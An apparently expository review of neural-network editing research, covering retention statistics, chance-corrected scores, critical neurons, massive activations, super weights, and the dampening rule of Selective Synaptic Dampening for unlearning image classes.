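| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

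Performance collapsed in every model on maths and on function calling, which means writing a command for another program with the right function name and arguments. Much of this happened because the models got the format wrong. After pruning, a program could read only 6 per cent of Llama's function calls and none of Qwen's.

Knowledge and safety seem to survive much better, keeping 0.57 to 0.87 of their scores, but a model that knows nothing still scores above zero on these tests. Suppose a model gets 65 per cent of four-option questions right before an edit and 45 per cent after. It appears to keep 45/65, or 69 per cent. But if it knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives 53 per cent before the edit and 27 per cent after, so it has lost half of what it knew. The general formula, with κ for the score from guessing, is

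$$\text{corrected retention}=\frac{\text{score after}-\kappa}{\text{score before}-\kappa}$$

In the example, retention corrected for chance is (45 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 0.5. A model that had lost everything would still score 25 by guessing, so its raw retention would be 25/65, or 38 per cent.

The correction changes Llama's result most. Its knowledge score was 0.32 before pruning, just 0.07 above chance, and fell to about chance afterward. Dividing by such a small margin also magnifies noise. With 300 questions, the standard error of the pruned score is about 0.025, over a third of the margin, so the corrected value of −0.05 is compatible with Llama keeping a fair part of the little it knew. Dhoka and colleagues call the knowledge results for Llama and OLMo fragile for this reason.

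For safety, κ is 0.5, the score of a model that refuses everything or nothing. The score averages the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, so answering more harmless requests can offset refusing fewer unsafe ones. The original Qwen refused 97 per cent of unsafe requests and 51 per cent of harmless ones, for a score of 0.73. One pruned and then retrained version refused 50 per cent of unsafe requests and 6 per cent of harmless ones, for a score of 0.72. Its retention is 0.99, although it refuses only about half as many unsafe requests as the original.

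Deleting an eighth or a quarter of a model's layers is far cruder than removing a capability, so these losses are a poor guide to how much damage a targeted edit would do, but they can help in choosing which tests to run first. When Dhoka and colleagues deleted only one of Llama's layers, its maths score fell to 0.35 of the original, while the other five abilities kept at least 0.75 of theirs.

### What size of loss a test can detect

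At the other extreme, *Fairness Pruning* makes edits so small that the damage may be too slight to see. The method runs a model on pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and scores each neuron by the average absolute difference in its output. It then zeroes the highest-scoring neurons, up to 40 of 131,072 in the experiments on Llama-3.2-1B.

Zeroing neurons had an inconsistent effect on bias. Zeroing five lowered a measure of religious stereotyping from 5.33 to 3.67 per cent on questions whose context did not settle the answer, but raised it from 3.74 to 4.63 per cent on questions whose context did. Zeroing 40 raised it on both kinds of question. The effect probably varied because the score used to choose neurons ignores sign, so the chosen neurons include some that increase stereotyping and some that reduce it.

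General ability seemed almost unchanged, with an average retention of 99.49 per cent. The abstract reports this figure for edits of up to 40 neurons, but it comes from four edits of 5 or 20 neurons, because the 40-neuron edit was tested only for bias. Individual results ranged from 97.93 to 101.34 per cent. Zeroing neurons probably did not improve the model, and the paper treats the values above 100 as noise. Noise of that size can also hide a real loss of 1.34 per cent.

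Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show how to work out what a benchmark can detect. Both models answer the same questions, so only the questions where one is right and the other wrong carry information. If a share p of the N questions changes in this way and the edit does no real harm, gains and losses balance on average, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

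$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{p/N}$$

Some of a model's answers change even without an edit. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model, sometimes with different hardware or software, rounding errors changed the correctness of 1.3 to 2.8 per cent of its answers. With about 20,000 questions, they could still attribute a drop of 0.3 points to real damage.

In *Fairness Pruning*, Llama-3.2-1B's lowest retention is on ARC-Challenge, a science exam with 1,172 test questions. Zeroing five neurons lowered accuracy by 0.77 points from 37.2 per cent, a net loss of nine questions. The paper does not report how many answers changed between right and wrong. If 2 per cent did, or 23 questions, the model lost 16 and gained 7, and a net loss this large would happen by chance about one time in twenty. If 5 per cent did, the split was 34 to 25, and the chance rises to about one in seven. All four edits lowered the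 ARC score, which is weak evidence of a small real loss, but they share the same questions and original model, so they are not four independent results.

A real loss has to be about 2.5 standard errors to be detected four times in five at the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate. With 1,172 questions and 5 per cent of answers changing, that is 1.6 points. The original model scored only 12.2 points above chance on this exam, so the test might well miss a loss of an eighth of its measurable ability.

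Perplexity, by contrast, worsened in all four runs, from 11.99 to at most 12.12, and it rose more with 20 neurons than with 5. So there was some damage, though by this measure it was tiny. The paper sensibly dropped school maths and instruction following because the original model was already so poor at them, but the remaining accuracy tests were all multiple-choice, so the effect on longer answers is unknown.

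### Setting a limit before choosing the edit

Noise is especially misleading when researchers try many edits and report the best, since the best benchmark score may be due to chance. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses a procedure that guards against this. The study is about steering vectors, but the procedure works for any edit whose strength can be adjusted, such as by changing β or the number of neurons zeroed.

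Raj first sets a tolerance of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For each strength of the edit, he measures the change in accuracy on three benchmarks and computes a lower confidence bound for each, a pessimistic estimate that allows for the limited number of questions. The worst of the three bounds must stay within the tolerance. If the bounds are −0.8, −2.7 and −1.4 points, the edit passes with a tolerance of 3 points but fails with a tolerance of 1, even if no benchmark actually fell by more than a point. Among the strengths that pass, Raj picks the one that changes the target behaviour most. He then tests that strength on new questions and does not try again if it fails.

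He applied this to seven behaviours in four models of seven or eight billion parameters, steering each behaviour both up and down, which makes 56 cases. At the 1-point tolerance, 32 cases had no usable steering strength. Of the other 24, 37.5 per cent still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions. The figure was 72.7 per cent at 3 points and 76.8 per cent at 5.

The result at 1 point is poor partly because the tests are too small for such a tight tolerance. With 1,500 questions and 5 per cent of answers changing, the lower bound is about a point below the measured change, so even a harmless edit would often fail.

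The procedure also limits losses only on the benchmarks it measures, and all three were multiple-choice. At the 3-point tolerance, accuracy on school maths, which Raj had left out of the limit, fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity rose by 6.63 per cent. The maths test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases, but an average loss of ten points is hard to dismiss. The protected benchmarks should include at least one generation task.

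### Controls for a fair comparison

Zeroing any 20 of a model's 131,072 neurons usually does no visible harm, so high retention after such an edit is weak evidence that the researchers chose the neurons well. They also need to zero 20 random neurons and run the same tests on both the target capability and the model's other capabilities.

Random neurons used for comparison should come from the same parts of the network as the chosen ones, because some layers matter more than others. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of neurons whose loss makes a model collapse, matched each one with a random neuron from the same layer and type of weight matrix. It also tested removing neurons with unusually large weights, which did some harm but did not cause the same collapse.

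Matching the number and location of the random neurons is still not enough if the chosen neurons are unusually active, because zeroing a neuron that is already near zero changes almost nothing. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore shifted random neurons by the same amount, relative to their normal variation, as the neurons it had linked to a language. The random shifts had about 1 per cent of the effect of the language-neuron shifts, and damaged the target language and other languages equally. Raj instead scaled random steering vectors until they changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vectors did, measured by KL divergence. The random vectors still barely changed the target behaviour.

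A comparison with only one random draw can mislead, because results can vary between draws. When *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed six random layers from a small model, the damage varied widely over five draws because some of them included critical early layers. *DV-Lens* (2026) edited selected columns of weight matrices and compared them with a single draw of random columns of similar size. The success rate was 30.82 per cent for the selected columns and 3.13 per cent for the random ones. A gap that wide probably does not depend on the draw, but its uncertainty is unknown.

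Soft and hard edits must also suppress the target equally for a comparison of their side effects to be fair. Otherwise, halving a set of neurons may do less damage than zeroing it only because it removes less of the target. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, comes close to this standard in a study of unlearning by further training. He taught models the birthplaces of invented people, trained them to forget some, and compared methods only once each had met limits fixed in advance. The limits were accuracy of at most 15 per cent on the forgotten facts, accuracy of at least 80 per cent of the original on the retained facts, and perplexity of at most 1.2 times the original. One method never met them on either model he tested.

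An earlier paper, *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024), equalises the side effects instead. It blends the edited model's weights with the original's until performance on other data returns to a set level, then compares how much of the target is still gone. This works for many methods but not for comparing hard pruning with down-scaling. Averaging a zeroed weight with its original value gives half the original weight (β = 0.5), so the adjustment turns the hard edit into a soft one.

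A fair comparison can vary the number of neurons for both edits, and also β for the soft one, using the same importance scores throughout. Researchers can then compare the least damage each method does at the same level of suppression. If no soft setting suppresses the capability as much as the application requires, low damage at a weaker level does not make up for the shortfall.

Measured suppression also depends on how the test collects and scores answers. When Wen and colleagues took only the model's most likely answer, pruning reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent. When they drew ten answers and counted a question as solved if any was right, accuracy fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent. Two edits that look equally effective on a single answer could therefore differ greatly for a user who asks ten times.

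## Zeroing a handful of neurons in large language models

A large language model usually still works after losing a few random neurons, but zeroing a few specific ones can leave it unable to write a sentence. An edit meant to remove one capability has to avoid these neurons. They are also a good test of the argument for down-scaling. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* looked for such neurons in 21 models and, in two of the models, measured the effect of scaling them down as well as zeroing them.

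### Finding the neurons

The search has two stages. The first ranks neurons by how strongly they react to noise. The researchers gave each model a 30-token passage from Wikipedia and recorded every neuron's output. They then added random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's input, and recorded the outputs again. A neuron's score is its average absolute change over K = 100 repetitions:

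$$\text{Imp}(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|a_s(x)-a_s(x+\alpha\,\epsilon_k)\right|$$

Here $a_s$ is the output of neuron s, x is the clean input, $\epsilon_k$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α = 5 sets the noise's strength.

The second stage checks whether the sensitive neurons matter. It zeroes the top-ranked neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until perplexity on the passage is at least ten times the original. The paper calls the neurons zeroed by then critical neurons. Because the search only adds neurons in ranked order, it can include unnecessary ones. In two small Llama models, though, all four critical neurons had to be zeroed to cause a collapse.

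The choice of passage hardly affects which neurons are identified. Sixteen texts in five languages all gave the same three neurons for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further for reasoning. Related models also share critical neurons. When the seven found in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct were zeroed in the older Meta-Llama-3-70B, the older model's perplexity rose from 4.35 to 33 million.

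### What the paper counts as a neuron

According to the paper, zeroing three of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in Qwen2.5-72B is enough to disable the model. That total can't refer to hidden feed-forward neurons, because the model has only about 2.4 million of them (80 layers with 29,568 each). The paper's figures also imply 62 million neurons for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 131,072 hidden feed-forward neurons.

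The paper identifies a neuron by its layer and its position in a component's output, and it searches both the attention and feed-forward blocks. But the outputs of all seven weight matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-72B still add up to only about 6.9 million. The paper's total may count each output again at every token position, but this is a guess.

Most of the critical neurons are outputs of the down-projection, W_out. This makes them channels of the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every block adds its result, rather than hidden neurons. Zeroing one of them cancels everything that a row of W_out adds to that channel, which in Qwen2.5-72B means 29,568 weights, whereas zeroing a hidden neuron cancels a column.

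Hidden neurons were less critical. In Llama models, zeroing an output of either input matrix zeroes the matching hidden neuron. Zeroing the ten top-ranked outputs of these matrices raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and from 13.5 to 16.5 in the 3B version. Zeroing ten random outputs of one of the matrices made almost no difference. Zeroing a thousand random ones raised the smaller model's perplexity to 113 on average, with a standard deviation of 191 over 100 draws, so a few draws must have included important outputs. Editing hidden neurons can therefore do serious harm by accident, but it is less likely to destroy the model outright.

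### How far the models collapse

| Model | Critical neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.7 | 1.58 million |
| Phi-3-mini | 13 | 8.24 | 95,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.1 | 1,280 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

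The abstract mentions a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude in the same sentence as the 72-billion-parameter model, but that figure belongs to Gemma-7B. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got worse by a factor of a few thousand. (A second table in the paper has it going from 6.48 to 22,315. The paper does not explain the two different starting values.)

A model that gave every token in Llama's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct reached 3.86 million, so it must be confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was much harder to disrupt. It took 45 neurons to raise its perplexity 14-fold, and a search of up to 1,000 neurons failed to produce a hundredfold rise. Some models seem to have no small set of neurons that disables them when zeroed.

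After its seven critical neurons were set to zero, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered "What is the capital of France?" with a row of backslashes. It scored zero on all seven benchmarks the researchers tried, including MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam where guessing would score about 10 per cent. The benchmarks required a readable answer, and some required little else. The researchers scored coding only on whether the response contained code, and multilingual maths only on signs of reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols and words like "therefore". The zeros show that the model could no longer produce readable text, but they aren't evidence that it lost its knowledge, nearly all of which should still be in the untouched weights.

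The damage also comes almost entirely from zeroing the neurons together. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, zeroing any one of the four raised perplexity from 17.92 to between 18.1 and 18.5. Zeroing all four raised it to 1.59 million, compared with the 19.6 expected if the separate increases in loss added up.

### Turning the same neurons down

To check that zeroing was the most destructive choice, the researchers multiplied the critical neurons of two 70-billion-parameter models by other values of β. The third column below shows the damage predicted by the quadratic rule, under which damage grows with the square of 1 − β. The prediction is fitted to the result for Llama at β = 0.5.

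| β | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Quadratic rule | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 2,370 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 5.54 | 5.54 | 7.97 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 5.62 | 7.90 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 6.09 | 9.91 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 6.67 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 | 8.09 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 25.2 | 126 |
| −5 | 189 | 4.6 million | 401 |

The rule describes the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Halving Llama's seven neurons raises the loss by ln(6.09/5.54) = 0.095, and zeroing them raises it by 13.45. The increase from zeroing is therefore about 140 times the increase from halving, while the rule predicts 4 times. For the DeepSeek model the ratio is about 36. The good match at β = −1 is probably luck, since at β = −5 the prediction is about 24,000 times too high.

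Down-scaling does far better here than the quadratic rule predicts, but for a different reason than the rule gives. The damage stays close to zero as β falls from 1 to 0.5, and the model is useless by β = 0.3, whereas the rule predicts a smooth curve that flattens out near β = 1. Anyone who lowers β in steps and watches perplexity could go from an apparently safe setting to a broken model in one step.

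Perplexity also shows no warning sign near β = 1, and at β = 0.8 it is slightly lower than the original. This may be why ranking neurons by gradient size, which the paper also tried, missed the critical ones. Zeroing up to 1,000 neurons chosen this way raised perplexity only modestly in the 70-billion-parameter models.

This abrupt drop in performance could also distort comparisons between soft and hard edits. If the neurons chosen for a capability include a critical set, halving them will seem to do little harm and zeroing them will seem disastrous, for reasons unrelated to the capability. Leaving such neurons out of both edits would help avoid this.

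### Massive activations

In the table, reversing the neurons' sign does much less harm than zeroing them, even though it is twice as large a change. The likely explanation involves the unusually large activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, a typical value is about 0.2, but a few exceed 1,000. These large values appear in two fixed channels and on only a few tokens, mainly the first word and the first full stop or line break. They emerge in an early layer, stay nearly constant through most of the network, and fade in the last few layers.

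The critical neurons probably produce or control these values, since they cluster in the first and last layers, mostly at the down-projection, and don't depend on the input text. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* argues that they are not just numerical outliers, because the collapse is the same in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic. That rules out rounding errors as the cause, but it doesn't show that the neurons' values are of ordinary size.

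A spike on the first token can affect the whole text because many attention heads put most of their attention on that token, a pattern known as an attention sink. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) suppressed three massive-activation channels in Llama-3-8B, and the sink disappeared.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain what the spike does. Before each block reads the residual stream, a step called RMSNorm rescales each token's list of d numbers to a fixed length:

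$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

If one number is huge, it accounts for nearly all of the length, and the rescaling shrinks everything else to almost nothing. Every later block then receives nearly the same input from that token, whatever the token was. Take a list of 4,096 numbers in which one is 1,000 and the rest have size 1, and multiply the large one by β:

| β | Large value after RMSNorm | Size of each other value |
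|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 63.5 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| −1 | −63.9 | 0.06 |

Halving the spike changes almost nothing, because RMSNorm scales it back up. Reversing it gives later layers the wrong sign but still hides the rest of the token. But zeroing it removes the constant and lets the token's ordinary contents through at about 16 times their usual size, an input that later layers did not receive at that position in training.

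This explains the flat stretch down to β = 0.5 and why −1 works better than 0. Reversal still does harm, presumably because later layers use the sign. In addition, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that late blocks remove the spike by adding a value of about the same size and opposite sign, which would no longer cancel a reversed spike.

The example doesn't explain why the real models already fail at β = 0.3. They may fail because some of the critical neurons help build the spike. The block that creates the spike roughly squares its input along one direction, so an input at 0.3 of its normal strength would produce only 0.09 of the normal spike. Nobody has traced this through Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so it remains a hypothesis.

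*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* reports some evidence against a role for normalisation. The model's "RMSNorm values" did not change during the collapse, and removing normalisation from any one layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did not prevent it. Neither test is decisive. RMSNorm's output has the same length whatever the input, apart from a learned rescaling, so measuring its size reveals little. The second test left normalisation in place in all the other layers.

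### Removal or the value zero

Replacing a neuron's output with its average removes all the information it carries about the input but keeps the constant part. If a model breaks when the neuron is set to zero but works when it is set to its average, the model depended on the constant and not the information.

Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations to zero in LLaMA2-7B, which made perplexity infinite. The same edit in LLaMA2-13B raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. When they set these activations to their average values instead, perplexity stayed at 5.47 in the 7B model and 4.88 in the 13B model, the same as in the originals. Zeroing an equal number of ordinary activations also did no harm. They concluded that massive activations work like fixed biases in a layer.

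The following year, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a wider range of models. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26.2 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
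| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Setting the values to their average was harmless in all six models, but setting them to zero had effects that ranged from negligible to extremely large. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would suffer. Gemma-7B is the most extreme case both here and in the search for critical neurons, further evidence that the two phenomena are related.

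The difference between zero and the average depends on how large a neuron's mean is compared with its variation. Replacing an output h, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, by a constant c causes an average squared change of

$$E\left[(h-c)^2\right]=\sigma^2+(\mu-c)^2$$

The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so setting it to zero causes about 330 times the squared change of setting it to its mean. The ratio is only 1.4 for an activation of median size, which has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. This fits the finding by Pochinkov and Schoots that most feed-forward neurons rest near zero, so zero is already close to their mean.

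Two studies from 2026 found little benefit from replacing values with their average instead of zero. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged weight matrices in five models of about a billion parameters and classified the resulting language errors with a test modelled on those for brain injuries. Zeroing weights and setting them to their average gave similar patterns of errors. But the study averaged the weights, not the neurons' outputs. The weights in a typical matrix are spread around zero, so their average is close to zero and the two edits are nearly the same. We therefore can't conclude much from this result about neurons with a large constant output.

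Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, did test replacing neuron outputs with their averages. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and the researchers wanted to know which neurons made them favour helpful or harmless answers. They trained 54 small reward models and ablated the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest average activation on the relevant data. Results varied much more from model to model when they used the average than when they used zero, so they chose zero for their experiments. The formula above doesn't predict this drawback. It covers one neuron at a time, and fixing a tenth of the neurons at their average outputs may produce a combination that no real input would.

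Setting massive activations to zero does harm because it removes a constant that the rest of the network relies on. Zeroing the critical neurons probably does harm for the same reason, but the scaling experiment tried only multiples of their original values, so it can't show whether the harm comes from losing a constant or from something else. For ordinary hidden neurons, the choice between zero and the average value seems to matter much less.

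Using the average is also difficult if the edit has to be permanent. Owen and colleagues computed separate averages for the first token and for later ones, and replaced only the massive values. A plain average over all tokens would not work, because a spike of 2,557 on one token of a 4,096-token text adds only 0.6 to it. Replacing the channel with that average would remove the spike almost as completely as zeroing the channel does.

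### Super weights

In some models, zeroing a single weight causes a collapse. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found such a weight in an early down-projection of Llama-7B. They compared zeroing this super weight with zeroing 7,000 other very large weights, some larger than it.

| Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
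|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Super weight at zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights at zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight at zero, massive activation restored | 721 | 50.1% |

The super weight multiplies an input that is already large, and the product is a massive activation. In LLaMA2-7B, the super weight feeds channel 2533 of the residual stream, one of the two channels where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations.

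Zeroing the weight reduced the massive activation by 75 per cent, in effect scaling it to β = 0.25. This makes the collapse of the larger Llama at β = 0.3 less surprising. However, restoring the activation by hand recovered only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must have other effects too. Part of the damage is a shift towards common function words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the super weight, the most probable next word was "the", at 9 per cent.

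In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag disputed how general this effect is. They zeroed between one and six weights in each of ten models. In five models they used locations published by Yu and colleagues, and all five collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity, for example, rose from 13.1 to 47,951. In the other five they chose the largest weights in the down-projections, and zeroing them had no effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's perplexity stayed at 12.21. They concluded that the effect does not apply to all language models.

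The second half of the experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it changed the method along with the models. Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for spikes in a layer's inputs and outputs, and they had already shown that most large weights can be removed with little harm. Other results suggest that at least some of the five unaffected models do have fragile parts. Owen and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.2-1B and 3B collapsed when their massive activations were zeroed, and *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* identified eleven critical neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Subramanian and colleagues did show, as they note, that size alone doesn't identify a super weight.

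One of their confirmations also shows that a model can be badly damaged and still do fairly well on a multiple-choice test. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-7B raised perplexity about 4,400-fold, from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on an easy four-option science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent.

They also tested whether such important weights are good to train. Training only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights lowered OLMo-1B's accuracy on the same science test to chance, while training 4,096 random weights in the same matrices raised it from 60.7 to 64.2 per cent in a single run. Most of these large weights can't be super weights in the original sense, since Yu and colleagues found at most six per model. But the result is another reason to keep targeted edits away from very large weights.

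Super weights may also explain why perplexity exploded when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues selected weights using a single set of prompts. Comparing the forget set with the retain set gives some protection against selecting super weights. The input to a super weight is about equally large on any text, so its activation norms on the two sets nearly match if the sets have similar numbers and lengths of texts. A rule that requires 2.7 times as much activity on the forget set would then not select it.

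## Forgetting an image class: from a pruning rule to a dampening rule

In 2023, Foster and colleagues introduced Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), a method for making an image classifier forget part of its training data. SSD scales down the weights that matter much more to the data to be forgotten than to the rest. With the published settings, it shrinks these weights so much that it is nearly hard pruning, although the paper derives the method by softening hard pruning in steps, which seems to support down-scaling. SSD's results depend more on which weights it selects than on how gently it scales them down.

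### Building the rule

The method relies on the idea that networks memorise some training examples using weights that do little else, and it targets those weights. It can leave weights that serve general features, because a network threatens privacy by recognising Jane Smith, not by recognising that a photo shows a person.

The Fisher information of weight i is $F^f_i$ on the forget set and $F_i$ on all the training data. The crudest rule zeroes every weight with $F^f_i > 0$. This would remove the forgotten class and nearly everything else, since most weights have some effect on any image. Foster and colleagues use it only as a starting point.

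Selective pruning zeroes a weight only if its importance on the forget set is more than α times its importance on the retain set. Foster and colleagues object that this rule is binary, treating a weight just over the threshold exactly like one far above it. Protecting the other classes then requires a large α, which spares too many of the weights that hold the unwanted information.

Their final rule therefore scales the selected weights instead of deleting them:

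$$w_i \to \beta_i w_i \ \text{ if } F^f_i > \alpha F_i,\qquad \beta_i=\min\left(\frac{\lambda F_i}{F^f_i},\,1\right)$$

More specialised weights get a smaller β. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the edit, and a smaller λ makes it stronger. The rule measures importance on all the training data instead of the retain set. The two measurements are nearly equal when the forget set is small, and engineers can compute importance on the full data once, store it and discard the data.

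Take four weights whose importance on all the data is 1. Each rule gives them these values of β:

| Importance on the forget set | 0.5 | 9 | 11 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero every weight with any importance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selective pruning, α = 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dampening, α = 10, λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Dampening, α = 10, λ = 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.11 |

With λ = 1, the dampening rule is still close to binary. It leaves the weight at 9 unchanged and removes 91 per cent of the weight at 11. The jump at the threshold disappears only when λ is at least α.

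### Forgetting rockets

The paper's main example uses ResNet18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, and CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The forget set was every training picture of a rocket. SSD, with α = 10 and λ = 1, changed 1.7 per cent of the weights.

| | Original | Retrained without rockets | SSD | Fisher Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on rockets, % | 80.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
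| Accuracy on the other classes, % | 76.3 | 72.8 | 74.5 | 1.2 |
| Rockets flagged by the membership attack, % | 93.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Seconds, including loading and testing | 111 | 1,805 | 120 | 28,744 |

The membership inference attack estimates whether a picture was in the training data. Models usually perform better on pictures they trained on, and this shows in their output probabilities. Foster and colleagues used a simple classifier to detect the difference, and it flagged 93.4 per cent of the rocket pictures as training data before the edit and 2.2 per cent afterwards.

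The goal here is untraining, so the standard is a model retrained without the forget set, not zero accuracy on that set. The two standards differ when the forgotten pictures are only part of a class. CIFAR-20 groups the same 100 classes into 20 broader ones. After retraining without pictures of the sea, ResNet18 still put 91.5 per cent of them in the right broad class, and the attack flagged 52.1 per cent. A model that classified far fewer of them correctly could reveal that someone had deleted something. Foster and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises other aircraft but calls a Boeing a mushroom.

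By this standard, SSD sometimes forgets too much. On CIFAR-20, a model retrained without baby pictures still classified 80.0 per cent of them correctly, compared with 8.9 per cent for a model after SSD. Someone who wants to remove a capability might prefer the lower accuracy.

The rocket result is not an independent test, because Foster and colleagues chose α and λ by a search on rockets and one other class. SSD's apparent advantage over retraining in accuracy on the other classes is also doubtful. All five retrained ResNet18 models scored about three points below the originals on CIFAR-100, although dropping one class should not make the other 99 harder. The retraining runs were probably worse than the original ones, so SSD's loss of 1.7 points from the original model is the better measure of damage.

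Zero accuracy on a whole class is also easy to achieve by lowering that class's bias in the final layer, even if the rest of the network still recognises the pictures. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) tested SSD and six other existing methods on a small classifier and found that several relied on such bias shifts and left information about the forgotten class in deep layers.

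Fisher Forgetting, an earlier method by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, adds random noise to every weight, with more noise on weights that matter more to the forget set. In this test it reduced accuracy on the other classes almost to chance and took 16 times as long as retraining. This is some evidence that editing few weights works better than editing all of them. It is little evidence about dampening, because the methods also differ in whether they add noise or shrink weights.

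### How soft the published settings are

SSD selects a weight only if $F^f_i > \alpha F_i$. For every selected weight, $F_i/F^f_i$ is then less than 1/α, and so

$$\beta_i < \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}$$

This gives an upper limit on β for each setting in the paper. The last column uses the quadratic rule, (1 − β)², to compare dampening with zeroing the same weights. The Vision Transformer is a larger classifier with 85 million weights.

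| Task | α | λ | β is below | Most damage that softness can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 19% |
| Vision Transformer, whole class | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 36% |
| Vision Transformer, part of a class | 25 | 1 | 0.04 | 8% |
| ResNet18, faces | 50 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

These figures are upper limits, for a weight exactly at the threshold. More specialised weights have a lower β. On the face data, SSD is effectively hard pruning. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses the CIFAR settings, α = 10 and λ = 1, when it runs SSD to remove single training records.

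β also has a lower limit, because $F_i$ is an average over all the data, including the forget set. If the forget set is a share q of the data, $F_i$ is at least $qF^f_i$, so β is at least λq. Rockets are 1 per cent of CIFAR-100, so even a weight that matters only for rockets should keep its sign and 1 per cent of its value. All the selected weights should then have β between 0.01 and 0.1, which leaves little room for the graded treatment that motivated the rule.

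An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that selection matters much more. When SSD removed the "baby" class from CIFAR-100 with α = 10, accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.4 to 44.1 per cent. With α = 20 it was 73.0 per cent, and accuracy on babies was still zero. λ was 1 in both runs, so every weight with a ratio above 20 got the same β in each. The only difference was that the first run also scaled weights with ratios between 10 and 20 down to 5–10 per cent of their size. Dampening was supposed to treat these borderline weights gently, but leaving them unchanged raised accuracy on the other classes by 29 points.

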